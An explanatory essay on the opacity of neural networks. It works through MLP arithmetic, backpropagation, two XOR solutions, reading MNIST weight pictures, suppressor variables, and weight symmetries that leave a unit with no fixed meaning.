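# Why neural networks are opaque: hidden layers, learned weights and the limits of reading a model's structure

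## How a fully connected network stores what it has learned

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Engineers use them for tasks that people find easy to do but hard to write rules for, like recognising a handwritten digit or transcribing speech. A designer picks the general form of the function, and a training procedure adjusts the constants against a large set of examples until the outputs are mostly right. Once training stops, the constants hold everything the network has learned. Anyone with the file can print the constants, but explaining what they mean is much harder. Researchers call this difficulty opacity.

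The simplest design is the fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. In the university lecture notes *Multilayer Perceptrons*, Grosse calls the name unfortunate because the perceptron was a 1950s algorithm for sorting things into two classes, and most MLPs have very little to do with it.

### Units, weights and layers

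A unit is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a constant, adds up the products, adds one more constant, and puts the total through a simple rule. The multipliers are the weights and the added constant is the bias. The result is the unit's activation, meaning the value it takes on this particular input. In symbols:

a = φ(w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn + b)

Here φ is the rule. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero.

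*But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from the mathematics-teaching site 3Blue1Brown, shows how weights can make a unit detect an edge. Suppose a unit receives the brightness of every pixel in an image. Its weights are positive on a short horizontal strip of pixels, negative on the pixels just above and below it, and zero everywhere else. The weighted sum is largest when the strip is bright and its surroundings are dark, so the unit responds to a small edge in that one place. A bias of −10 would keep the unit at zero until the weighted sum passed 10.

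A layer is a set of units that all receive the same inputs. Collect the inputs in a column x, write each unit's weights as one row of a matrix W, and stack the biases in a column b. One line then gives the activations h of the whole layer:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU acts on each entry separately. The whole design depends on having a nonlinear function like this between layers. Without one, two layers in a row would compute W2(W1x + b1) + b2, which equals W2W1x plus a constant, so a single layer with the matrix W2W1 could do the same job. Hanada (2026) works through this collapse in *Deep Learning for Physicists* and concludes that adding layers is pointless without a nonlinear rule.

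This section uses 3Blue1Brown's classifier of handwritten digits as its running example. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which makes 784 inputs. Two layers of 16 units each follow, then an output layer of 10 units, one for each digit. The output unit with the highest value gives the answer. 3Blue1Brown chose 16 because it fitted nicely on the screen, not for any deeper reason. The parameters add up as follows.

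| Step | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels to first hidden layer | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 16 |
| First to second hidden layer | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 |
| Second hidden layer to outputs | 16 × 10 = 160 | 10 |
| Total | 12,960 | 42 |

That comes to 13,002 parameters, and nearly 97% of the weights sit in the step from the pixels to the first hidden layer. (The lesson starts out with an older rule, the sigmoid, which squeezes every total into the range from 0 to 1, and then explains that people now tend to use ReLU. The count is the same either way.)

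To classify an image, a computer does three rounds of multiplying and adding, using the 13,002 numbers in the network's file. Whatever the network has learned about eights is somewhere in those numbers. The file contains no example digits to compare the image with, and no rule that an 8 has two loops.

### How training sets the numbers

The numbers start out random, and the untrained network's answers are useless. The training data are images with their correct labels; the usual collection is MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. For a single image, 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* defines the cost as the sum of squared differences between the ten outputs and the ten values they ought to have, which are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. Averaging over all the training images gives one number that measures how bad the current 13,002 parameters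 are. Calculus then supplies the gradient, a list of 13,002 slopes, one per parameter, each giving the effect of a small nudge to that parameter on the cost. The procedure moves every parameter a little way downhill:

new value = old value − (learning rate) × (slope for that parameter)

Training repeats this step many times, usually with a fresh batch of images each time, in a process called gradient descent. The process is like a ball rolling into one of many valleys, where the starting point determines which valley it reaches.

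The labels specify what the ten output units should do but not what the 32 units in between should do, which is why those units are called "hidden". Grosse explains that designers don't know in advance what these units should compute, so the network has to learn it during training. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), presents this as a convenience, because the designer only has to find the right general family of functions and can leave the exact function to training.

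So how does a hidden unit get its weights, if nobody specifies a target for it? Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the 1986 chapter that made the method famous, gave the answer that practitioners still use. The procedure runs the network forwards, compares the outputs with the labels, and then passes the errors backwards through the same connections. For a hidden unit j the error signal is

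δⱼ = f′(sⱼ) × Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ

where sⱼ is the unit's weighted sum, f′ is the slope of the activation rule at that sum, and the sum on the right runs over the units k that unit j feeds. With ReLU the slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't. This backward pass, called backpropagation, is also what makes training affordable. Hanada estimates that for a million parameters, testing a small nudge to each one would take about a million forward runs, whereas backpropagation needs one forward and one backward sweep.

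In the formula, the change to a hidden unit depends on the errors further along and on the current weights of its outgoing connections, which are also changing at every step. No term refers to edges, loops or any other part of a digit. A hidden unit ends up with whatever weights happened to reduce the total error, given what all the other units were doing at the time. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes this as feedback, in which each weight's update depends on the gradient, the gradient depends on all the weights, and each update changes those weights.

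3Blue1Brown motivates the two hidden layers of 16 units with the hope that units in the first will respond to small edges and units in the second to loops and long lines. But nothing in the training procedure assigns them these roles. The trained network labels about 96% of new images correctly, yet 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* reports that its hidden units did not take on the imagined roles.

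### Two networks for one task

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how much freedom this leaves. The task is XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

A single weighted sum can't compute XOR. Getting 0 at (0, 0) requires a bias of 0, and getting 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) then requires both weights to be 1. But those weights give 2 at (1, 1), where XOR is 0. Two hidden units are enough, and here are two ways to set them.

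The counting network:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2h2

The comparing network:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

| Input (x1, x2) | XOR | Counting: h1, h2 | Counting: y | Comparing: h1, h2 | Comparing: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
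| (0.5, 0.5) | none | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks give the right output on all four inputs. In the counting network, h1 is the number of inputs that are on, h2 is above zero only when both are on, and the output is h1 − 2h2, which is zero when both are on. In the comparing network, h1 is how far x1 exceeds x2, h2 is how far x2 exceeds x1, and the output is their sum, |x1 − x2|. The input (1, 1) brings both hidden units to their highest values on this task in the counting network but leaves both at zero in the comparing network.

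Each network has six weights, and three of them are the same in both. The weights from x1 to h1, from x2 to h2, and from h1 to the output are all +1. Someone who knew only that the weight from x1 to h1 is +1 couldn't tell whether it was helping to count or to compare. Each set of output weights is also correct only for the hidden units it came with. Attaching the comparing network's output weights to the counting network's hidden units changes the four answers to 0, 1, 1, 3, and the opposite swap gives 0, 1, −2, 0. In this sense, a network's knowledge of XOR lies in all its weights together, and a reader can't pick out a share of it in any single weight.

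In the bottom row of the table, where the input is (0.5, 0.5), the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. Neither is wrong, because XOR isn't defined there. For inputs between 0 and 1, the counting network computes 1 − |x1 + x2 − 1| and the comparing network computes |x1 − x2|. These agree along the edges of the square, including the four corners where XOR is defined. Inside the square, they differ by twice the distance to the nearest edge, so the difference is greatest at the centre. Someone who tested only the four corners would conclude that the networks were the same. The digit classifier's outputs are unspecified over a much larger space, because MNIST gives the correct answer at only 70,000 points in 784 dimensions.

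Teachers also present other solutions. Grosse uses hidden units that switch fully on or off, one for "at least one input is on" and one for "both are on", similar to the counting network. Hanada combines a unit for "not both" with a unit for "at least one", and the output unit turns on only when both hidden units are on. Rumelhart and his co-authors need only one hidden unit, for "both", because they also connect the inputs directly to the output. So even for a task with four cases, a reader can't expect to find a standard set of hidden units.

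The backpropagation formula suggests that training doesn't settle which arrangement a network learns. Suppose the output is too low on some input where h2 is active. In the counting network the weight from h2 to the output is −2, so the error signal pushes h2 down. In the comparing network that weight is +1, so the same mistake pushes h2 up. Training tends to refine whatever arrangement is already forming from the random starting weights, and it may not produce a working one at all. Hanada trained a network of this shape (two inputs, two ReLU units and a sigmoid output, nine parameters in total) from random starts for 100,000 steps at a time, and got a good result only about once in three or four tries, even though good weights existed in every case. Rumelhart and colleagues found such dead ends irrelevant in a wide variety of tasks. The two reports are compatible, because a network with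 just two hidden units has little spare capacity if one of them gets stuck at zero.

The hand-built pair proves only that the task leaves the choice open. Experiments are needed to show how much trained networks vary in practice. The pair is also easy to interpret because each hidden unit can be described in one line, which need not be true of a larger network. Hanada also trained a digit classifier with just four units in each hidden layer, and it got more than 80% of images right. (That score is unremarkable, since a model with no hidden layer reaches about 90%.) Four units are too few to have one for each of the ten digits, so a digit has to correspond to a combination of activations at that layer, which researchers call a distributed representation.

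### What "opaque" means when nothing is secret

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and governments may keep a system secret, which is what "opaque" suggests in ordinary speech. Most people may be unable to follow a system because reading code is a specialist skill. And the way an algorithm optimises over very many dimensions may not match the way people reason and attach meaning to things. Only this mismatch applies to the digit classifier, because nobody is hiding the classifier and a patient school student could follow its arithmetic.

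The philosopher Paul Humphreys had already described something similar in computer simulations. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The opacity is essential if human nature makes it impossible for anyone to know them all. This definition is useful because it treats opacity as a relation between a process and a knower. Its weakness, as Stein and Raidl note, is that the literature is often vague about which elements are relevant.

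The digit classifier uses 12,960 multiplications to classify one image, which a person could do in 18 hours at five seconds each. If the relevant elements are the steps of the calculation, that person could know every one of them, and the network is not essentially opaque. Yet after doing every step, the person would be no closer to explaining why the network classified the image as a 7. So either the digit classifier isn't essentially opaque, or the relevant elements must include more than the steps. The second option seems clearly right to anyone who has tried to read such a network, but the definition must then specify what else counts as a relevant element.

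Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) breaks transparency into parts that one can check. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Both XOR networks pass both tests. The digit classifier is not simulatable on any sensible reading of "reasonable time", and it is only partly decomposable. Anyone can understand its 784 inputs, which are pixels, and its ten outputs, which are digits. Only the weights and the 32 hidden units lack an intuitive explanation.

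Simulatability depends largely on size. Lipton accepted the awkward consequence that a big enough linear model or decision tree lacks it, while a compact neural network might have it. A network can also be decomposable without being simulatable, as a construction in Grosse's notes shows. Each input is −1 or 1, and the network has one hidden unit for every possible input pattern. The unit that recognises (−1, 1, −1), for example, has the weights −1, 1, −1 and a bias of −2.5, so only that pattern brings its total above zero. The output weights are then set to the right answer for each pattern. Every hidden unit in this network has a clear meaning, but for black-and-white images of 784 pixels it would need 2^784 hidden units, about 10^236, and what it stored would be a lookup table. Grosse writes that memorising the training set in this way "isn't very interesting". A reader could find every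 answer in the table and still learn nothing general about what makes an image a 7.

A finished network that is open to inspection is still opaque if people can read every number in it but nobody can describe what it computes in a way that is both shorter than the calculation and informative. The comparing network is not opaque, because "it takes the difference of the inputs and ignores the sign" accounts for all of its weights and lets a reader predict its output at (0.5, 0.5). People have no such description of the digit classifier, and reading through its 13,002 numbers does not give them one.

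People often confuse this question with a separate one, why training produced these particular weights. Stein and Raidl distinguish *prediction opacity*, which is not knowing what real-world patterns the finished function encodes, from *learning opacity*, which is not understanding how the weights evolved during training. They point out that learning opacity can't come from lack of access, since researchers have the algorithm, the data and the settings, and can watch every update. Someone could save all 13,002 parameters of the digit classifier after each step and still be unable to explain why they changed as they did.

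Stein and Raidl explain this by comparing training to the complex systems of natural science. Besides the feedback between weights and gradient, they stress that training is sensitive to how the weights are initialised and to the training data. They cite experiments in which changing one setting of the random starting distribution determined whether a network trained successfully at all, and others in which the choice of distribution changed the test error by up to 12%. They also cite a case where altering a single training image, by an amount invisible to the eye, flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The evidence on initialisation is a bit weaker than the comparison with complex systems suggests, because the experiments compare different methods of drawing the starting weights, and Stein and Raidl concede that it is debatable whether such a change is small. But their practical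 conclusion, that even experts often can't predict the rough effect of such choices without running the training, is well supported.

They also suggest that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, and that trying to reduce opacity except by building interpretable systems from the outset "might be a pipe dream". This is at least arguable for learning opacity. It doesn't follow for prediction opacity, because their argument concerns the path that training takes and barely addresses how readable the resulting network is. If one of Hanada's random starts had ended at the comparing network, a reader could see at once that it computes |x1 − x2|, even if nobody could explain why that start led there.

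## What the weights of a digit classifier look like as pictures

The most direct way to read the digit classifier is to draw its weights. Each unit in the first hidden layer has one weight for every pixel, so its 784 weights fit the same 28 by 28 grid as the image. With the highest weight coloured white and the lowest black, the grid shows where ink raises the unit's sum and where ink lowers it. How much anyone can learn from the picture depends a lot on the network.

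### With no hidden layer, the weights look like digits

The simplest network for this task connects the 784 pixels directly to the ten outputs, using 7,840 weights and ten biases. The weights for each output can be displayed as a picture. *Looking inside neural nets*, a chapter of ml4a's online course, shows all ten pictures, which look like blurred digits. The one for 0 is a pale ring with a dark middle. Pixels in the ring usually have ink when the digit is a 0, while pixels in the middle have ink mostly when it is another digit.

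The training rule gives a more exact reason for the resemblance. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams derive the gradient for a weight as the product of two numbers, the error signal of the unit it feeds and the value of the input it comes from. For a unit that looks directly at the pixels, one training image x therefore changes all 784 weights at once:

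change in weights = −(learning rate) × δ × x

Here δ is the unit's error signal, a single number, and x is the whole image. So each step adds a faint copy of the training image to the picture, or subtracts one. For the 0 output, training adds zeros and subtracts the other digits, with the most weight on the images that the network gets most wrong. The finished picture is the random starting weights plus a weighted sum of training images. (This is exact for plain gradient descent. Popular variants rescale the step for each weight.)

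These blurred digits work fairly well. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this shape that got 92.50% of test images right.

The pictures also depend heavily on the data. ml4a trained the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and accuracy fell to 37%. The weights became blobs of average colour, though those for ships and aeroplanes were blue around the outside, as one would expect. An average of many MNIST zeros still looks like a zero, because every digit was shifted to put its centre of mass at the centre of the grid (*THE MNIST DATABASE*). Cats face different ways and sit in different places in the photographs, so their average doesn't look like a cat.

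### With hidden layers, they mostly don't

ml4a then inserted a hidden layer of ten units between the pixels and the outputs. Some of the new pictures looked like "pseudo-digits" and others like pieces of digits, such as half loops, diagonal lines and holes. Each hidden unit feeds all ten outputs, so its picture no longer belongs to any one digit. The update rule still adds and subtracts copies of training images, but now the sign and size of each copy depend on errors from all ten outputs, passed back through the unit's current outgoing weights. A unit might accumulate some of the 3s and some of the 7s while subtracting other 3s.

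3Blue1Brown's network classifies about 96% of images correctly, but the pictures of its first-layer weights are harder to read. 3Blue1Brown describes them as "almost random", with some loose, blobby patterns and none of the little edges that had motivated the design.

These descriptions are impressions by eye from teachers who each show one network, and nobody scored the pictures. "Half loops" and "almost random" may differ partly because different people were looking. Training time also affects how the weights look. scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a documentation page, trains 40 hidden units for only eight passes through the data, reaches 95.3% accuracy, and says longer training would make the weights look much smoother. Still, neither of the networks with better than 95% accuracy comes with a description of its units that a reader could use to predict an answer.

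3Blue1Brown also gave its network an image of random noise. The network classified it as a 5, about as confidently as it classifies a real 5, rather than giving ten low or ten equal outputs. 3Blue1Brown attributes much of this to the narrow training, because every training image was a clear, centred digit and the cost function rewarded only full confidence. The test used one noise image and one network, so there is probably nothing special about 5. It is relevant to the pictures because many weights that have no effect when the network sees real digits do affect its response to noise.

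### Weights that real digits never test

The clearest case is at the border. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 MNIST images. The weights on those pixels always multiply zero on these images, so their gradient is exactly 0 at every training step and they keep their random starting values. 3Blue1Brown's network has 65 × 16 = 1,040 such weights, or 8% of all its parameters. In the pictures they appear as speckle around the edge, and a viewer can't tell them apart by eye from weights that training shaped.

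Baek and colleagues point out that nothing in ordinary training pushes these background weights to shrink. When they trained their network with a different cost function, most of the outer weights went almost exactly to zero. Accuracy was 92.49%, practically the same as before, so the speckle had evidently not been helping the network classify digits.

The same thing can happen in the middle of the picture, where every pixel gets plenty of ink. Suppose someone adds a pattern d to a unit's weights. The unit's sum becomes

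(w + d)·x + b = (w·x + b) + d·x

If d·x is close to zero for every real digit, the sum and the cost hardly change, so training barely constrains d. If d·x is exactly zero on every training image, plain gradient descent can't change the weights in that direction at all, because every update is a combination of those images, and the weights' component in that direction stays at its random starting value.

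A pattern could easily be the most striking thing in a picture of the weights and still have almost no effect on the classifier's output for digits. Suppose we add 0.1 to the weights on the black squares of a 28 by 28 checkerboard and subtract 0.1 on the white squares. These changes cancel over any two-by-two block of solid ink (0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0), so the checkerboard has no effect inside a pen stroke and only a little at the soft grey edges of MNIST's strokes.

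In noise, neighbouring pixels don't match, so their contributions don't cancel. If each pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, the same checkerboard typically moves the unit's sum up or down by about 0.8. This probably helps explain why the network gives such a definite answer to noise, although 3Blue1Brown didn't test it.

A reader can't tell from a particular picture whether its speckle does anything, and has to check how the unit's sum behaves on actual digits.

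### Shuffled pixels train an equally good network

People look for edges and loops in these pictures, and both depend on which pixels are next to each other. A fully connected layer doesn't use that information, because the sum w1x1 + w2x2 + … is the same in any order. 3Blue1Brown notes that the training algorithm doesn't use it either.

Applying one fixed shuffle of the 784 pixel positions to every training and test image would make the images look like static to a person. If the starting weights are shuffled the same way, every unit still computes the same sums, gets the same error signals and makes the same updates. Training then ends with the same network, except that its first-layer weights are in a different order. The starting weights are drawn at random, so the shuffled start is usually just as likely as the original.

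Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, ran the experiment on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. He mainly studied convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across the image and so rely on neighbouring pixels, and used a fully connected network as the baseline. The table gives the best test accuracy for each.

| Images | Fully connected, normal | Fully connected, shuffled | Convolutional, normal | Convolutional, shuffled |
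|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.0% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 88.9% | 57.3% |

The shuffle made no real difference to the fully connected network on any of the three datasets, and on MNIST its accuracy was almost identical throughout training. The convolutional network's accuracy fell by 1.3 points on MNIST and by more than 31 on CIFAR-10. *Position* (2025), a paper on predicting a network's performance on new data, reports a similar result for a larger convolutional network, whose error on MNIST rose from 2.2% to 6.0% in one set-up.

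The first-layer weights of the shuffled MNIST network would look like static if drawn as pictures, even though the network works as well as the normal one. Anyone who knew the shuffle could put the pixels back and get a more familiar sort of picture. A unit can therefore do something systematic even when its picture looks like static. This is also why edges were not guaranteed to appear in the pictures. When a fully connected network's weights do look smooth, the smoothness comes from the images, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and not from anything in the layer.

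### The bias, the cut-off and the outgoing weights

A picture of a unit's 784 weights also leaves out its bias, which can matter as much as all the weights together. With its bias of −10, the edge detector from 3Blue1Brown's first lesson outputs zero on most images. Changing the bias would change the unit's output but not the picture. With a large positive bias, the sum would stay above zero on every image, so ReLU would never cut it off and the unit would pass on a plain weighted sum of the pixels. With a very negative bias, the unit would output zero on every image.

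The picture also doesn't show what later layers do with the result. Activity in a unit that responds to ink around the rim could raise the output for 0 or lower it. ml4a could interpret its ten hidden units only by putting the output weights next to the pictures: the output for 0 gives more weight to hidden units that respond to ink around the outside, and the output for 1 gives more weight to those that respond to ink in the middle. This is manageable with one hidden layer of ten units. For its own network, 3Blue1Brown suggests drawing a 3, slowly extending it into an 8, and watching which first-layer units change when the answer does. This is good advice, but it means experimenting on the units' activity, with the picture only as an aid.

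### Weights that cancel noise

Even for a plain weighted sum, with no cut-off and no later layers, there is a problem with reading a large weight as a sign that the input carries useful information. The best-known account is by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Brain researchers often train a linear classifier on recordings from many channels and then take the channels with large weights to be the ones where the relevant brain activity shows up. Haufe and colleagues give a tiny example in which this goes wrong:

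- x1 = s + n
- x2 = n

The signal s might be whether an experimental condition is present. The noise n is something like a heartbeat, which both channels pick up and which can swamp the signal. The best weights are (1, −1), because x1 − x2 = s exactly. The two weights are equal in magnitude, but the second channel contains no signal, and its weight serves to remove the heartbeat from the first. Haufe and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a surgeon uses such weights to decide where to cut and removes the wrong tissue.

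The useless channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the two classes average +1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1 but have the same average in channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label, and channel 2 alone has 0.04. The best combination reaches 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

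Haufe and colleagues separate two things that people tend to run together. A *filter* is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data. A *pattern* is how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Classifier weights are filters, and people read them as patterns. For a linear model with one output there is a simple conversion, up to an overall scale:

a = Σx w

where w is the filter, a is the pattern and Σx is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how they vary together. In the heartbeat example, if the signal has variance S and the independent noise has variance N, the calculation is

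- a1 = (S + N) × 1 + N × (−1) = S
- a2 = N × 1 + N × (−1) = 0

and the pattern correctly puts all of the signal in channel 1. Brain-imaging researchers still use this conversion, for example in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*.

Later work calls inputs like x2 suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) suggests that lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs, since they don't indicate what the object is but affect the pixels that do. According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the problem affects common methods for explaining a model's predictions as well as the reading of raw weights. In handwriting, pen thickness could plausibly be a suppressor. A dark patch in the blurred picture for 0 might mean that ink there is evidence against a 0, or it might correct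 for the extra ink a thick pen leaves elsewhere. The ml4a pictures can't show how often this happens in MNIST networks.

Haufe and colleagues offer their conversion for linear models and warn that nonlinear ones have the same difficulties. But a first-layer hidden unit's sum is linear in the pixels before ReLU, so the formula can also be applied there, where it would give the covariance across real digits between each pixel and the sum. The always-blank pixels would come out at exactly zero, and idle texture like the checkerboard would almost vanish, because d·x hardly varies. These covariances should show what the unit responds to better than the raw weights do, though they still omit everything that happens after the sum.

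### Why the second hidden layer has no picture

A unit in the second hidden layer of the digit classifier has 16 weights, one for each unit in the first layer. Those 16 units don't have positions in the image, so there is no grid to put the weights in.

No single weighted sum of the 16 first-layer pictures describes a second-layer unit on every image, because of the ReLU between the layers. Multiplying each picture by the weight the second-layer unit gives it and adding the results, which in matrix terms is W2 times W1, produces a 28 by 28 picture that includes every first-layer unit. But a first-layer unit that is at zero on some image contributes nothing on that image, so its picture should be left out of the sum. The set of units at zero changes from image to image, and with 16 units there are up to 2^16 = 65,536 possible sets, each with its own composite picture.

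The two XOR networks show how misleading the single composite can be. In the comparing network, the hidden units have weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and the output adds the two units, so the composite is (0, 0), a blank picture, even though the network computes |x1 − x2|. In the counting network, turning on one input from (0, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1, but the composite is (1, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (−1, −1), which suggests that each input lowers the output.

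*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), an article in the online journal Distill, tackles this problem in InceptionV1, a large convolutional network that classifies photographs. It compares the network's weights to the instructions in a compiled program, which mean little until someone has worked out what the stored values stand for. The researchers therefore label the units first, using feature visualisation, a technique that generates an image to activate a chosen unit strongly. A person can then view a weight as connecting two images instead of two numbered units, and may be able to see why it is there. For example, one unit that responds to cars has weights that favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels below.

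Voss and colleagues also multiply weight matrices together, in a real image classifier, and call the result "expanded weights". This worked well for a unit that responds to a black-and-white centre. Its strongest inputs came from a mix of units that separate black and white from colour, and the expanded weights showed that together these inputs respond to an absence of colour in the middle. The method failed for units that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture. These units respond whether the fine texture is on the left or the right. The two cases have opposite weights, which cancel in the product, as they did in the blank picture of the comparing network, so an earlier unit with a strong influence seems to have none.

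Voss and colleagues mostly looked at the largest weights, and they say they don't know how much is hidden in the many small ones. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, object that the generated images can themselves be hard to interpret, so the method "only moves the interpretability problem from weights to features".

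That objection seems too strong for InceptionV1, where labelling units with pictures often helps because a picture of a wheel is much easier to work with than a column of numbers. It is about right for the digit classifier. The image that gives a first-layer unit its highest sum has full ink wherever the weight is positive and none wherever it is negative, so the label would be a black-and-white copy of the same confusing picture.

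### Where the pictures are informative

Weight pictures can at least help diagnose training problems. According to scikit-learn's page, weights with no visible structure may never have been used, and very large weights may mean that the learning rate was too high or the penalty on large weights was too weak. But by the shuffling argument, a lack of visible structure is weak evidence that weights went unused, unless the pixels are in their natural order.

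The best-known readable pictures come from the first layer of convolutional networks. Fleuret, in *Looking at parameters*, shows the 32 first-layer filters of LeNet, a small convolutional network, after training on MNIST. Each filter is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, and they look like edges at various angles. 3Blue1Brown had hoped to find much the same kind of pattern in a different kind of layer trained on the same digits. In AlexNet, an influential network for photographs, Fleuret points out filters for stripes, for a green spot on red and for a diagonal red strip on blue. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) even claims that first-layer filters always include oriented edges, whatever the architecture or training data.

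LeNet's filters avoid several of the problems above. The network applies each filter at hundreds of positions in every image, so all 25 weights encounter ink, unlike the border weights in the digit classifier. Each filter covers a patch large enough for an edge but too small for a mixture of whole digits. The layer's design also takes into account which pixels are next to each other.

This advantage is limited to the first layer. Fleuret calls LeNet's second-layer filters harder to interpret, because each has 32 grids and takes first-layer activations as input rather than brightness. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues make the same point about colour. A filter in AlexNet's first layer can be printed as a colour image because its three channels are red, green and blue, but the channels in hidden layers don't correspond to colours.

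People can also read the first-layer weights of a fully connected network that was one of the earliest trained by backpropagation. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) made up two family trees of the same shape, one with 12 English people and one with 12 Italians. The trees contain 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt …", using 12 relationships such as father, niece and aunt. The network receives a person and a relationship and has to activate the right relative or relatives. Each of the 24 people has a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicates anyone's age, nationality or place in the family. The person's input goes through a layer of only six hidden units before the network combines it with the relationship.

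Hinton drew the 24 weights into each of those six units as two rows of black and white rectangles, with each Italian below the matching English person. Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encodes the generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. Unit 6 encodes the branch of the family. None of the six encodes a person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The likely reason is that words like "aunt" already determine the sex of the answer, and none of the 12 relationships depends on the sex of the person it starts from.

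He trained the network on 100 of the facts and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three right in another run with a different random start. Four facts are a very small test, but the results suggest that the units capture something real about the families, since the correct answers never appeared with those questions in training.

This picture works mostly for reasons that don't apply to the digit pictures. Exactly one person is on at a time, so a unit's sum is the weight for that person plus the bias, and the picture is a complete table of how the sum varies from person to person. Adding any nonzero pattern d to the weights would change the sum for at least one of the 24 people, because d·x is just the entry of d for the person who is on. In the digit classifier, many pixels are on at once, and only the total of their contributions matters.

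The layout and the training also made Hinton's weights easier to read. He had designed the families, so he knew to look for nationality, generation and branch, and he arranged the people to make them visible. Shuffling the 24 columns would have made the picture harder to read without affecting the network's performance. He also reduced every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. Over the 1,500 updates of the full run, this would shrink a weight with no gradient to about 5% of its starting value, so the rectangles that stayed large showed the useful weights. Without this decay, the network learned the 100 facts in 573 passes, and Hinton used the longer run to get a clearer picture. Even then, he gave an interpretation for only three of the six units.

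## Why a single weight or hidden unit has no fixed meaning

In the family-tree network that Hinton drew, unit 2 encoded a person's generation. Different random starting weights could have put generation in unit 5, or spread it over all six units. Spreading it out would be a much more serious problem for a reader, because no single unit would then encode generation, whereas moving it to unit 5 would change only the unit's number.

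### Reordering and rescaling

Swapping two units in the first hidden layer of the digit classifier, along with each unit's 784 incoming weights, bias and 16 outgoing weights, doesn't change the output for any image, because every unit in the second layer adds up the same terms in a different order. Each of the two hidden layers has 16 units, which can be arranged in 16! orders, or about 2 × 10^13. Together, the two layers allow about 4 × 10^26 different weight files that classify every possible image identically.

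ReLU also allows rescaling. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and its outgoing weights by 1/c leaves the function unchanged. If we do this to one unit of the comparing network for XOR, with c = 100, we get

- h1 = ReLU(100x1 − 100x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = 0.01h1 + h2

and y is still |x1 − x2|. Someone who took the size of a weight as a sign of its importance would conclude that h1 is far more sensitive than h2, and that the output hardly uses it. Both conclusions would be wrong.

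Which changes are harmless depends on the activation rule. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects the known cases. With tanh, an S-shaped rule that runs from −1 to 1, flipping the sign of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A picture of the unit's weights and its photographic negative are then equally valid. With no activation rule between two layers, any invertible matrix G can be inserted without changing the output, because (W2G⁻¹)(GW1) = W2W1. The units could then be mixed in almost any proportions, so it would be pointless to ask what one of them represents. ReLU mostly prevents this because it acts on each unit separately. Its cut-off, which spoiled the composite pictures of the second layer, also makes it reasonable to look at units one at a time.

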